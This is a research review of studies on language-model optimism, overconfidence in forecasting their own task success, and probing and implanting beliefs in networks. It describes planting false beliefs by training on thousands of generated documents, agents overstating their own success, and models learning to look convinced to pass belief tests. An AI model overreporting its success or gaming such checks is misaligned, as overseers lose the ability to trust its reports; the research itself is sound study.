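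Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training. Scores fell by 6 to 16 points for all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points for all four Llama models. The one Gemma model's score rose by 54 points. The one Mistral model's score fell by 3, but before post-training that model gave a usable answer only about a tenth of the time.

In another test, the researchers replaced "a person" with "you" or "your friend", which changed the results by less than 2 points in both models they tried. This is at most weak evidence that models are no more hopeful about themselves than about strangers. The benchmark's standard instructions tell the model that it is an outside observer and not a participant, so the word "you" may have had little effect. The new wording also gave the model no more influence over the outcome.

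### What the score measures

If we remove the brackets, the formula becomes

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The score is therefore positive whenever the two answers add up to more than 100. Suppose the student really has a 60 per cent chance of passing. A model that answers 80 for passing and 20 for not passing is much too optimistic, but it scores zero. A model that answers 70 and 50 scores +20. A model that answers 50 and 70 also scores +20, even though it gives failing the higher probability.

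The paper's own examples have the same problem. Its abstract describes a model that gives a startup a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure. The formula would score these answers as −15, or pessimistic. In the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72 per cent chance of passing and a 20 per cent chance of not passing, and the paper calls this pair of answers pessimistic.

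For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama report the average answers to the two questions separately. They say that a classical optimist would average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, but none of the six does. The last column of the table averages the success answer with 100 minus the failure answer, which cancels any tendency to give high numbers to whatever the question describes.

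| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

On average, GPT-5.4, Haiku and Gemini Pro gave failure a higher probability than success, yet the benchmark classifies them as optimistic. Haiku and Sonnet have scores of opposite sign but the same implied chance of success.

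We can't tell even from the last column whether a model is optimistic, because nobody knows how many of these imaginary people would succeed. All six models' averages would be too high if the right figure were 40 per cent and too low if it were 60. The data do show that most models assign too much probability in total. This tendency seems to be a stable feature of each model. Across six languages, the standard deviation of the score was 7.2 points between models but only 1.5 between languages.

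One possible cause is a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. Another is grammar, since good outcomes are typically stated in the affirmative ("passes") and bad ones in the negative ("does not pass"). *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people misjudge the probability a model assigns to an event when it uses negative wording, whether or not the event is desirable. A fairer benchmark would include bad outcomes stated in the affirmative, such as "the pipe bursts".

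The comparisons before and after post-training need the same correction. The smallest Llama model's two answers added up to 66 before post-training and 107 afterwards. This change could mean that rewards had tilted the model's forecasts towards good outcomes, or equally that the model had learned to agree more. The researchers report only the total score for these models, so we can't tell which happened.

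### Forecasts that researchers could check

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with actual results. They asked three models to propose changes to machine learning programs, half the time to improve the program and half the time to make it worse. Five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then saw each change and predicted the program's new score. The code was already written, so these were close to action-fixed forecasts.

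The researchers could use 269 of the changes. For changes that made no difference, all five models predicted roughly no difference on average, whereas we would expect a consistently optimistic model to predict an improvement. For a change that improved a program by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations, and the weakest model predicted about 0.5.

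The models' forecasts were, if anything, slightly too bold for both good and bad changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, but even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would predict smaller effects than the most extreme results. If its forecasts matched the results as closely as Opus 5.5's did, it would predict an average improvement of about 1.0 for such a change.

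They also checked whether models were more hopeful about their own ideas than other models were. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to +0.08. However, half of those ideas were meant to make the program worse. A model that was too sure its ideas would work as intended would expect too much improvement from half of them and too much damage from the rest, so the two errors would cancel. Separating the ideas by their purpose would reveal this overconfidence.

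### Forecasts of their own success

Overconfidence is much easier to find when models forecast whether they will complete a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software repairs. Other copies of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after it was finished. The copies that forecast before and after the work could read the files but not run the code. A final group also reviewed the finished repairs but was told to look for bugs.

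| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

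Kaddour and colleagues say all their results show overconfidence, but Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic three quarters of the way through a repair. Its confidence fell about as much on repairs that later succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop wasn't a sign that it could tell which repairs were going wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. In a second experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer software tasks and gave a new forecast after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

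More recent models also overestimate their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks at a computer terminal before they took any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

### Why overconfidence isn't evidence of a goal

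Gemini's forecasts averaged 77 per cent after it had finished the repair, when no further effort could change the result. Only 22 per cent of its repairs worked, so the forecasts were too high by about 2.5 in log-odds. This is an error about the repair, whatever Gemini was trying to achieve. Such forecasts aren't a sign that the models want to succeed, since an agent can want its repair to work and still know that it probably won't.

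The models in these studies may overestimate their success because they fail to notice their own mistakes, not because they expect good things to happen. Success is always the good outcome in these studies, so either cause would produce the same forecasts. To tell which is responsible, an investigator would have to make success undesirable and see whether the forecast falls.

The instruction to look for bugs comes closest to this, because it gave the reviewer a new aim, in which finding a fault counted as doing the job well. It lowered the average forecasts by 12 to 15 points. But it also told the reviewer where to look, so we can't tell whether the new aim or the closer attention lowered the forecasts. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, which suggests that the model became more pessimistic without getting better at finding faults.

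Kaddour and colleagues also asked GPT and Gemini to judge each other's repairs on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own repairs an average 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51 per cent. Gemini gave its own 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. A general tendency to favour one's own work can't explain Gemini's answers, which make some sense if Gemini could tell that GPT's repairs were better.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. The researchers showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with one of its four possible answers, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The models' confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage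 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

No action could make the answer right at that stage, so this looks like a biased belief, but it could also be a reasonable inference from how replies are usually produced. In ordinary use, a model's reply contains its own best answer, and these models chose correctly about 73 per cent of the time on average. The researchers tried all four answers in turn, so only a quarter of the planted answers were right. A model that mistook a planted answer for its own could reasonably give it a high probability of being right, much as the network with the two boxes treated its own random choice as an expert's.

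Training may also reward confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 research finding that the networks that score answers during post-training often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. A model could learn from this to sound confident even if none of the outcomes it forecasts are among its goals.

### Learning from failure

An optimistic belief should weaken when a model sees itself fail. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could decline any contract and could see the results of those it had already accepted. The researchers selected the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them.

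At the ninth contract, every model still predicted that it would solve more than half. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make better decisions, while GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed. But nine contracts provide little evidence. Suppose a model starts with a forecast of 80 per cent based on the equivalent of 20 earlier tasks. If it then succeeds four times and fails four times, it should forecast 20/28, or 71 per cent, which is still too high. The experiment would have to run for much longer to distinguish a model that learns slowly from one whose beliefs don't respond to evidence.

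Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half the contracts, although its stated forecasts had fallen only a little. Models generally accepted a contract when their forecast was above some threshold, so Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the inflated forecasts, and that the models were risk-averse. Sonnet's confidence might also have fallen more than its stated forecasts did. As in the kidney-screening example, stated forecasts and decisions alone can't show whether this happened.

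### Good news, bad news and agency

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested whether a language model learns more from good news than from bad, as some studies of people suggest. They used Claude 1.3, a model several generations older than those above. It visited imaginary casinos and repeatedly chose between two slot machines. The researchers then looked for the learning rule that best explained its choices:

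new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

They fitted separate values of α for rewards that were better than expected and rewards that were worse, and the best fits were 0.87 and 0.10 respectively. A learner that kept those rates indefinitely would have a long-run tilt of ln(0.87/0.10), or 2.16, and would estimate that a machine that paid out half the time paid out about 90 per cent of the time.

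In a second task, Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid. It learned more from bad news than from good news about the machine it hadn't chosen. Confirmation bias describes this better than optimism does, since Claude learned most from results that made its choice look right.

In the third task, some results came from Claude's own choices and others from visits when "someone else played". For its own choices, Claude again learned more from good surprises (learning rate 0.35) than from bad ones (0.08). For the other player's results, a single learning rate explained Claude's behaviour better than two did, so Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry disappears when the model isn't making the choices.

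Claude chose which machine to play but couldn't influence whether it paid out. If choosing a machine made Claude overestimate its odds, that was a biased belief. Someone applying the controllability test hastily would mistake it for a goal, as they would with human optimism.

The experiment doesn't establish even that much. The instructions said that the other player's winnings would not count towards Claude's total, so when Claude stopped making the choices, it also lost its stake in the result. The researchers also inferred Claude's estimates from its choices and never asked it for a forecast. A model that tends to repeat its own choices would seem to ignore losses, and this habit might not affect how it learned from someone else's visits.

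Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks they trained by reward to play the slot machines. These networks outperformed both Claude and people, so unequal learning rates may simply be a good way to win. A player can choose well even if it overestimates both machines, as long as it knows which one is better.

Newer studies don't settle whether current models have the same asymmetry. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fits only one learning rate to each model, so it can't show whether models learn differently from good and bad news. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that models doing similar tasks explored much more after negative rewards than after equivalent positive ones. They suggest that models have learned expectations about the usual scale of rewards from their training text. Schubert and colleagues'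 second and third tasks gave rewards of +1 or −1, so Claude may have reacted partly to the minus sign.

Other experiments show that models can resist evidence, or overreact to it, for reasons unrelated to good outcomes. *DERELAB* (2026) reports confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task, though the bias was weaker when a model reasoned at length first. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models gave advice against their answer about 2.6 times the weight it deserved, and supporting advice nearly the correct weight. But they held on to an answer more firmly when they could see that it was their own, and this effect disappeared when the answer came from another model.

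The best recent evidence suggests that models are pessimistic about outcomes that clearly matter and that they can't affect. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compares how models revise their estimates of a patient's risk after signs of improvement and after matched signs of decline. Signs of decline moved the estimates 4.8 percentage points more than signs of improvement when the evidence was weak, and 19.7 points more when it was strong.

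The larger response to bad news could be partly arithmetic. Suppose a patient's risk is 20 per cent, and the news multiplies or divides the odds by four. The risk should rise to 50 per cent or fall to 6 per cent, so even an unbiased forecaster would move further after bad news. The paper therefore divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. This gives 30/80 for bad news and 14/20 for good news, which makes the same forecaster seem to respond more to good news. When the evidence was moderate or strong, the models responded more to bad news on both the raw and the scaled measures, so the pessimism may be real if the matched good and bad signs were equally informative. Measuring the changes in log-odds would have given a clearer answer.

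### The missing comparison

To run the controllability test properly, researchers would ask one model about the same outcome with and without control over it, while keeping the action the same. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Schubert and colleagues came close, but they changed the model's stake along with its control. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played a slot machine with a 30 per cent chance of tripling their bet. In some games a model had to bet $10 each time, and in others it could choose any amount from $5 to $100. The choice gave the models control over the bet but not the odds. The researchers measured how much the models bet and how often they went bankrupt, but not what the models expected.

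*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that an earlier study of forecast updating used whatever news it could retrieve, without controlling which way the news pointed. A review called *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) says it has not yet been tested whether states in language models that resemble good or bad feelings bias judgement as such feelings do in people and animals.

The missing experiment could use two ways of repairing a program, one that passes its tests 60 per cent of the time and one that passes 30 per cent. The model would see a record of past attempts instead of being told these rates, because models tend to repeat any rate stated outright. The model would choose the repair in half the trials, and a coin toss would choose it in the rest. In each half, passing would sometimes win points and sometimes lose them. After each choice, but before the tests run, the researchers would ask the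 model how likely the 60 per cent repair is to pass if someone uses it.

The table shows what different agents would forecast, assuming that any bias has a strength of 1.10 in log-odds, as in the lever example.

| Agent | It chooses, passing wins | Coin chooses, passing wins | It chooses, passing loses | Coin chooses, passing loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal but no bias | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
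| Optimistic about everything | 82% | 82% | 33% | 33% |
| Overrates any repair it chooses | 82% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Optimistic only when in control | 82% | 60% | 33% | 60% |

The agent with a goal gives the same forecast whether passing wins or loses points, but it would pick the better repair in the first case and the worse one in the second. The agent that overrates its choices would pick the same way, so when passing loses points, it would reject the better repair and forecast that repair's result accurately. The studies of software agents cover only trials in which success is good. In those trials, an agent that overrates its own work would give the same answers as one that is optimistic only when in control.

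## Have beliefs and goals been found separately inside networks?

A model's stated forecast may not reflect the information it acts on, so researchers have also looked inside networks. They have learned to read some beliefs from internal activity and to implant new ones by training. They have had less success with goals, which they still mostly infer from what a network does.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure an agent's beliefs and values separately and check whether its actions followed from them. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It moved around a grid of 81 squares drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square. At every step it saw the whole grid, wrote some reasoning, and moved up, down, left or right. The researchers analysed 3,194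 of these decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move without writing any reasoning first.

To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes to read three facts from its internal activity: where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. One set of probes read the activity just before the reasoning began, and another just after it ended. Together, the three probe outputs give a probability for each of the 142 possible situations in the grid.

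To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning. They calculated a value for each situation from the network's activity in that situation, and adjusted the calculation until it best predicted the model's own moves, assuming that

P(move) is proportional to exp(value of the situation the move leads to)

### Two sources of regret

A move's regret is how much less valuable its result is than the best result available. A move can have regret because the agent is unsure where it is, or because the agent chooses badly given its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues separate these two causes.

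Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.6 that the agent is in square A and 0.4 that it is in square B. Moving left is worth 10 from A and nothing from B. Moving right is worth nothing from A and 10 from B. Moving up is worth 7 from either. On average, left is worth 6, right is worth 4 and up is worth 7, so the agent should move up.

An agent that knew its location could always get 10. This agent is unsure of its location, so its best choice has an expected reward of 7, and the difference of 3 is the value of knowing the state. If it moves right, its expected reward is only 4, and the further loss of 3 is the belief–action gap. The two losses add up to its expected regret of 6.

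The table gives the averages for all decisions, and for decisions in situations that the researchers had not used to train the probes.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | New situations, before reasoning | New situations, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
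| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, although the beliefs had become vaguer. In new situations, the location probe picked the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Guessing would be right 2.6 per cent of the time. The probe came within one step of the right square 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not improve the moves simply by giving the model a sharper picture of the grid.

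The values are the weakest part of this analysis, because the researchers fitted them to the model's moves and did not find them independently. In new situations, the fitted values predicted 29.2 per cent of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2 per cent of those made after reasoning. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. A move adds to the belief–action gap whenever the fitted values favour a different move, so values that predict badly will create a gap by themselves. Some of the apparent improvement after reasoning may therefore come from a better fit.

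The fitting also assumes that the model knows its true situation. If the model turned left because it was wrong about where it was, the researchers would infer that it valued what lay to the left. Different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same behaviour, and the probes don't remove this ambiguity because the researchers used the decoded beliefs only after fitting the values.

The decoded beliefs may also be too vague, because the probes read only three tokens, while the network can look back at the grid in its input at any point. In 15 situations, the researchers asked the model directly whether each neighbouring square was blocked, and it was always right. The probes were right between 73 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction.

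These direct questions give better evidence of a gap because they don't depend on the fitted values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted its reasoning at many points to ask for its preferred move and for answers to six questions about the grid. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct.

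Some of the questions were about what would happen after each possible move, such as whether the model would then have the key. The answers are action-fixed forecasts, so the study comes close to the controllability test. But the result of every move in this grid is certain, which leaves little room for optimism. The researchers also never made the key or the goal square undesirable to see whether the forecasts changed.

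### Readable information and used information

A probe can show that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. A model that has just read "you have the key" will probably carry that fact in its activity for a while, whether or not the fact affects its next move. A powerful probe can also work out part of the answer itself, by combining clues that the network never combines.

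To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Okcu and colleagues first did this with the text of the model's reasoning. When they gave the model the reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice always changed the preferred move when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6 per cent of cases.

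Editing the internal activity had much less effect. The researchers could use activity in the last dozen tokens of reasoning to predict fairly well how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But when they steered at the same place by adding a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activity in those tokens with activity from another decision worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

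These edits tested whether the activity controlled the choice of move. The researchers didn't edit the location that their probes had decoded, so we don't know whether changing that belief would have changed the move. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed edit doesn't show that the network ignores the information. The network may hold other copies of it, or the edit may have missed the part that matters.

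### A map that explains some mistakes

The study builds on work from February 2026 that used the same model. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured goal-directedness from behaviour alone, comparing how well a model did on a task with how well it should do given its skill at each part. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked at internal activity, because an agent that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing its goal sensibly with a faulty map.

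The researchers trained a probe to predict what each square of a grid contained from the network's activity and the square's coordinates. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. On grids of 121 squares, its accuracy was 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry, often marking several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal. But the most likely square for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

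On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the decoded one, so many of the model's mistakes may come from false beliefs about the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a wrong move may by chance fit any map that misplaces the agent or the goal. The moves also generally fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so some of the errors in the maps probably come from the probe rather than the model.

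Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning, when the probe got the next five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map also became harder to read after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the network's activity encode less about the layout of the grid and more about the next move.

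The word "goal" can be misleading here, because the probe finds the network's belief about where the goal square is. An agent that wanted to avoid the square would need the same belief.

One of their behavioural experiments raises the question of belief or goal more directly. The researchers put a key in a grid with no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The model may have acquired something like a desire for keys from text about games, or it may have wrongly believed that it would need one. The map probe had no category for keys or doors, so it couldn't distinguish these explanations. The update-resistance test might distinguish them if the researchers told the model that the key opened nothing and checked whether it still went to pick it up.

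The study included neither test. It comes closest to the controllability test because it compares a belief read from the network with the truth. But the average distance between the decoded and true locations doesn't show the direction of the errors. An optimistic map would tend to put the agent closer to the goal than it really was.

### Moving the cheese

An older and much smaller network was easier to redirect. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead. Three measures of distance, including how far the cheese was from the corner, correctly predicted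 which it would do in 82.4 per cent of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at a key junction in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They could also often send the network to a new spot by raising one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels.

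The network uses this information. Mini and colleagues call it a representation of a goal, but the results fit a changed belief at least as well. After an edit, the network behaved as if the cheese had moved. It ignored the edited location when that location was far from the corner, as it often did with real cheese. The edit seems to have changed the network's belief about where the cheese was without changing its attraction to cheese.

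The attraction to the corner is just as ambiguous. The network might have a goal of reaching the corner, or it might still have a belief that the cheese is there, which was true throughout its training. The cheese is visible elsewhere, so the behaviour resembles resistance to evidence against that belief. But the researchers studied only how the network chose its moves, not where it believed the cheese was. If a similar network also predicted where it would be rewarded, an investigator could check whether an edit moved the prediction along with the agent. An edit that changed the belief about the cheese should move both, while one that changed the goal should move only the agent.

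Redirecting language models in this way has been harder. The steering that failed for Okcu and colleagues used the same general method, and Arghal and colleagues could change their model's moves only by editing every layer at once. In the maze network, moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network also had other ways of tracking the cheese. A language model may spread this kind of information over many more places. Edits can still work in such models. Arghal and colleagues cite a network trained to predict Othello moves, whose internal record of the board affected its predictions.

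### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can give a network a new belief and see how it behaves, instead of searching for one it already has. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news events to the absurd idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

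They judged how deeply the model believed a claim in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven.
- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument.
- **Internal representation** is whether the network's activity for the claim resembles its activity for things it already knew to be true.

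The implanted claims generally did well on all three, except for the most absurd ones. The model kept most of them when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and also through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning had little effect, and in a separate test, Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Under the same pressure, the model often abandoned claims that the researchers had only put in the prompt.

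The researchers also gave the model a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, and its belief in the false claims fell substantially. Without this result, the update-resistance test might have classified these beliefs as goals. They then gave the original, untrained model search results that supported the false claims. For most kinds of claim, its beliefs shifted towards the falsehood about as far as the trained model's had shifted towards the truth.

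This comparison provides the baseline for the update-resistance test. The implanted claims responded to search results about as much as the model's ordinary knowledge did, as we would expect of beliefs. Arguments did little to change them, but an argument may contain little new evidence. Web documents changed the model's answers most, and system prompt instructions changed them least.

The experiment is still not a full update-resistance test. The researchers counted how many answers agreed with the claim, which doesn't show how far each piece of evidence moved the model's probability. The model may also have repeated the search result without believing it. Since a search result doesn't change the network's weights, the false belief would return in the next conversation. An investigator therefore has to decide whether to supply contrary evidence in a conversation or through further training.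 Most importantly, the researchers implanted no goals for comparison, so we can't tell whether a goal would have responded differently.

Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues is relevant to the controllability test because it changed what was at stake. They told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did so convincingly when answering ordinary questions. They then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For technical falsehoods and for events from before the model's training ended, the pretending model gave up the claim much more often than the model with the implanted belief. The pretending model was following an instruction, which avoiding harm could outweigh. The model with the implanted belief had no reason to change its answer, because it behaved as though the false answer was the safe one.

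### Can a probe detect disbelief?

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. They did the same for false claims that were only in the prompt, even though the model abandoned those claims under pressure. So when a probe classifies a claim as true, the model doesn't necessarily believe it deeply.

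In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, researchers trained a probe to find any direction in the network's activity that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained it on 59 topics and tested it on the sixtieth. The probe detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so even where the probe succeeded, it may have detected traces of those words rather than disbelief.

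Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by the claim. After training on 10,000 claims, the model answered simple questions about new claims by acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt 86 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent for the original model. These beliefs were weaker than beliefs implanted one at a time, and the model gave them up more easily when a user objected.

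To check for hidden doubts, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a network into the words that activity makes more likely in the output. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the translation. When the models processed false claims, the count was high for the original model, but for the trained model it was as low as for true claims. This supports the idea that the trained model wasn't just acting as if it believed the false claims, although a network could represent doubt in a form that the lens doesn't translate into those words.

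They also rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised its scores on most of their measures, but they warn that it also made the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned to look convinced. Tests for goals and beliefs would also become harder to trust if developers trained models to pass them.

### Reasoning towards a preset answer

People sometimes reason towards a conclusion they have already chosen, and language models can do something similar. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was that an expert had chosen answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers labelled its reasoning "motivated". They then kept only the cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

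Probes could predict these switches before the model had written any reasoning. They scored between 65 and 82 per cent. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When the task was only to distinguish cases where the model had switched from cases where it would have given the hinted answer anyway, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read all the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

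The researchers also trained a probe to read the hinted answer from the network's activity. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. In the middle, its accuracy was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and near the end it was 95 per cent. In Qwen and Gemma, the hinted answer was easy to read at the end even when the model had rejected it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features that predict a switch help to cause it.

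The researchers' label "motivated" covers two explanations. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that switches to the expert's answer may have changed its belief about which answer is right. Or it may have a goal of agreeing with the expert, whatever it believes. The researchers suggested every answer in turn, so most of the hints were wrong, but this information wasn't available to the models.

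The experiment comes closest to the controllability test, since a model can't change which answer is correct. But the researchers recorded only the model's choice, not the probability it assigned to each answer. They could ask for those probabilities and tell the model that the expert had picked an answer at random. If the model then assigned the hinted answer no higher a probability than before but still chose it, its choice would depend on something other than a belief about the answer.

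## How could both tests be run on an internal representation?

Nobody seems to have applied both tests to the same internal representation. The closest study is *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played a maze game. On a fixed turn, an unavoidable wind carried the player onto a tile worth either 15 or minus 15 points. In half the games, the model learned three turns in advance which tile it would be. The researchers took the difference between the models' average activity after good and bad outcomes as a candidate direction.

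Adding this direction at its natural strength to the main model, Qwen3-4B, changed 3.8 per cent of moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1 per cent. By comparison, a bad announcement changed about 41 per cent of the moves before the wind, and a good one about 24 per cent. The model hardly depended on the direction, because when the researchers removed it, the gap between the model's behaviour after good and bad announcements shrank only from 0.313 to 0.303 on their measure.

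They also replayed finished games with one sentence changed. Swapping a good announcement for a bad one, or vice versa, reversed the average reading along the direction one turn after the wind. Swapping the sentence that said where the player had landed had about a sixth of the effect. A lasting desire for points shouldn't reverse when the model gets different news, so the direction looks more like an estimate of how well things are going.

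Training the model with rewards in mazes strengthened this resemblance. After training, the direction improved predictions of the reward still to come by much more than before, and removing it at three layers narrowed the gap in behaviour by 19 per cent, up from 2 per cent. However, Li and colleagues didn't measure the probability the models assigned to each outcome, and the announcements presented the result as certain, so we don't know whether steering changed any forecasts.

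### A proposed protocol

The proposed protocol below combines methods that researchers already use separately. In this example, a network plays a simple game in which it can either open a chest, which contains a star 60 per cent of the time, or take a coin. A wheel then spins and awards a star 60 per cent of the time, whatever the network did. A star is worth two coins to the network.

1. Find a candidate direction by comparing the network's average activity in two kinds of situation, such as games in which stars count towards its score and games in which they don't. Check the direction on new games.
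2. Steer up and down along the direction at several strengths, and also remove it. Do the same with random directions of equal size.
3. At each strength, record how often the network opens the chest. Then let a random draw decide for it, make sure it knows this, and record its forecast of finding a star when it has to open the chest. Record its forecast for the wheel too.
4. Switch the steering off and start a fresh game. Show the network larger and larger batches of records in which chests and wheels produced few stars. After each batch, measure the activity along the direction, the choice and both forecasts.
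5. In another fresh game, tell the network that stars no longer count, and repeat the measurements.

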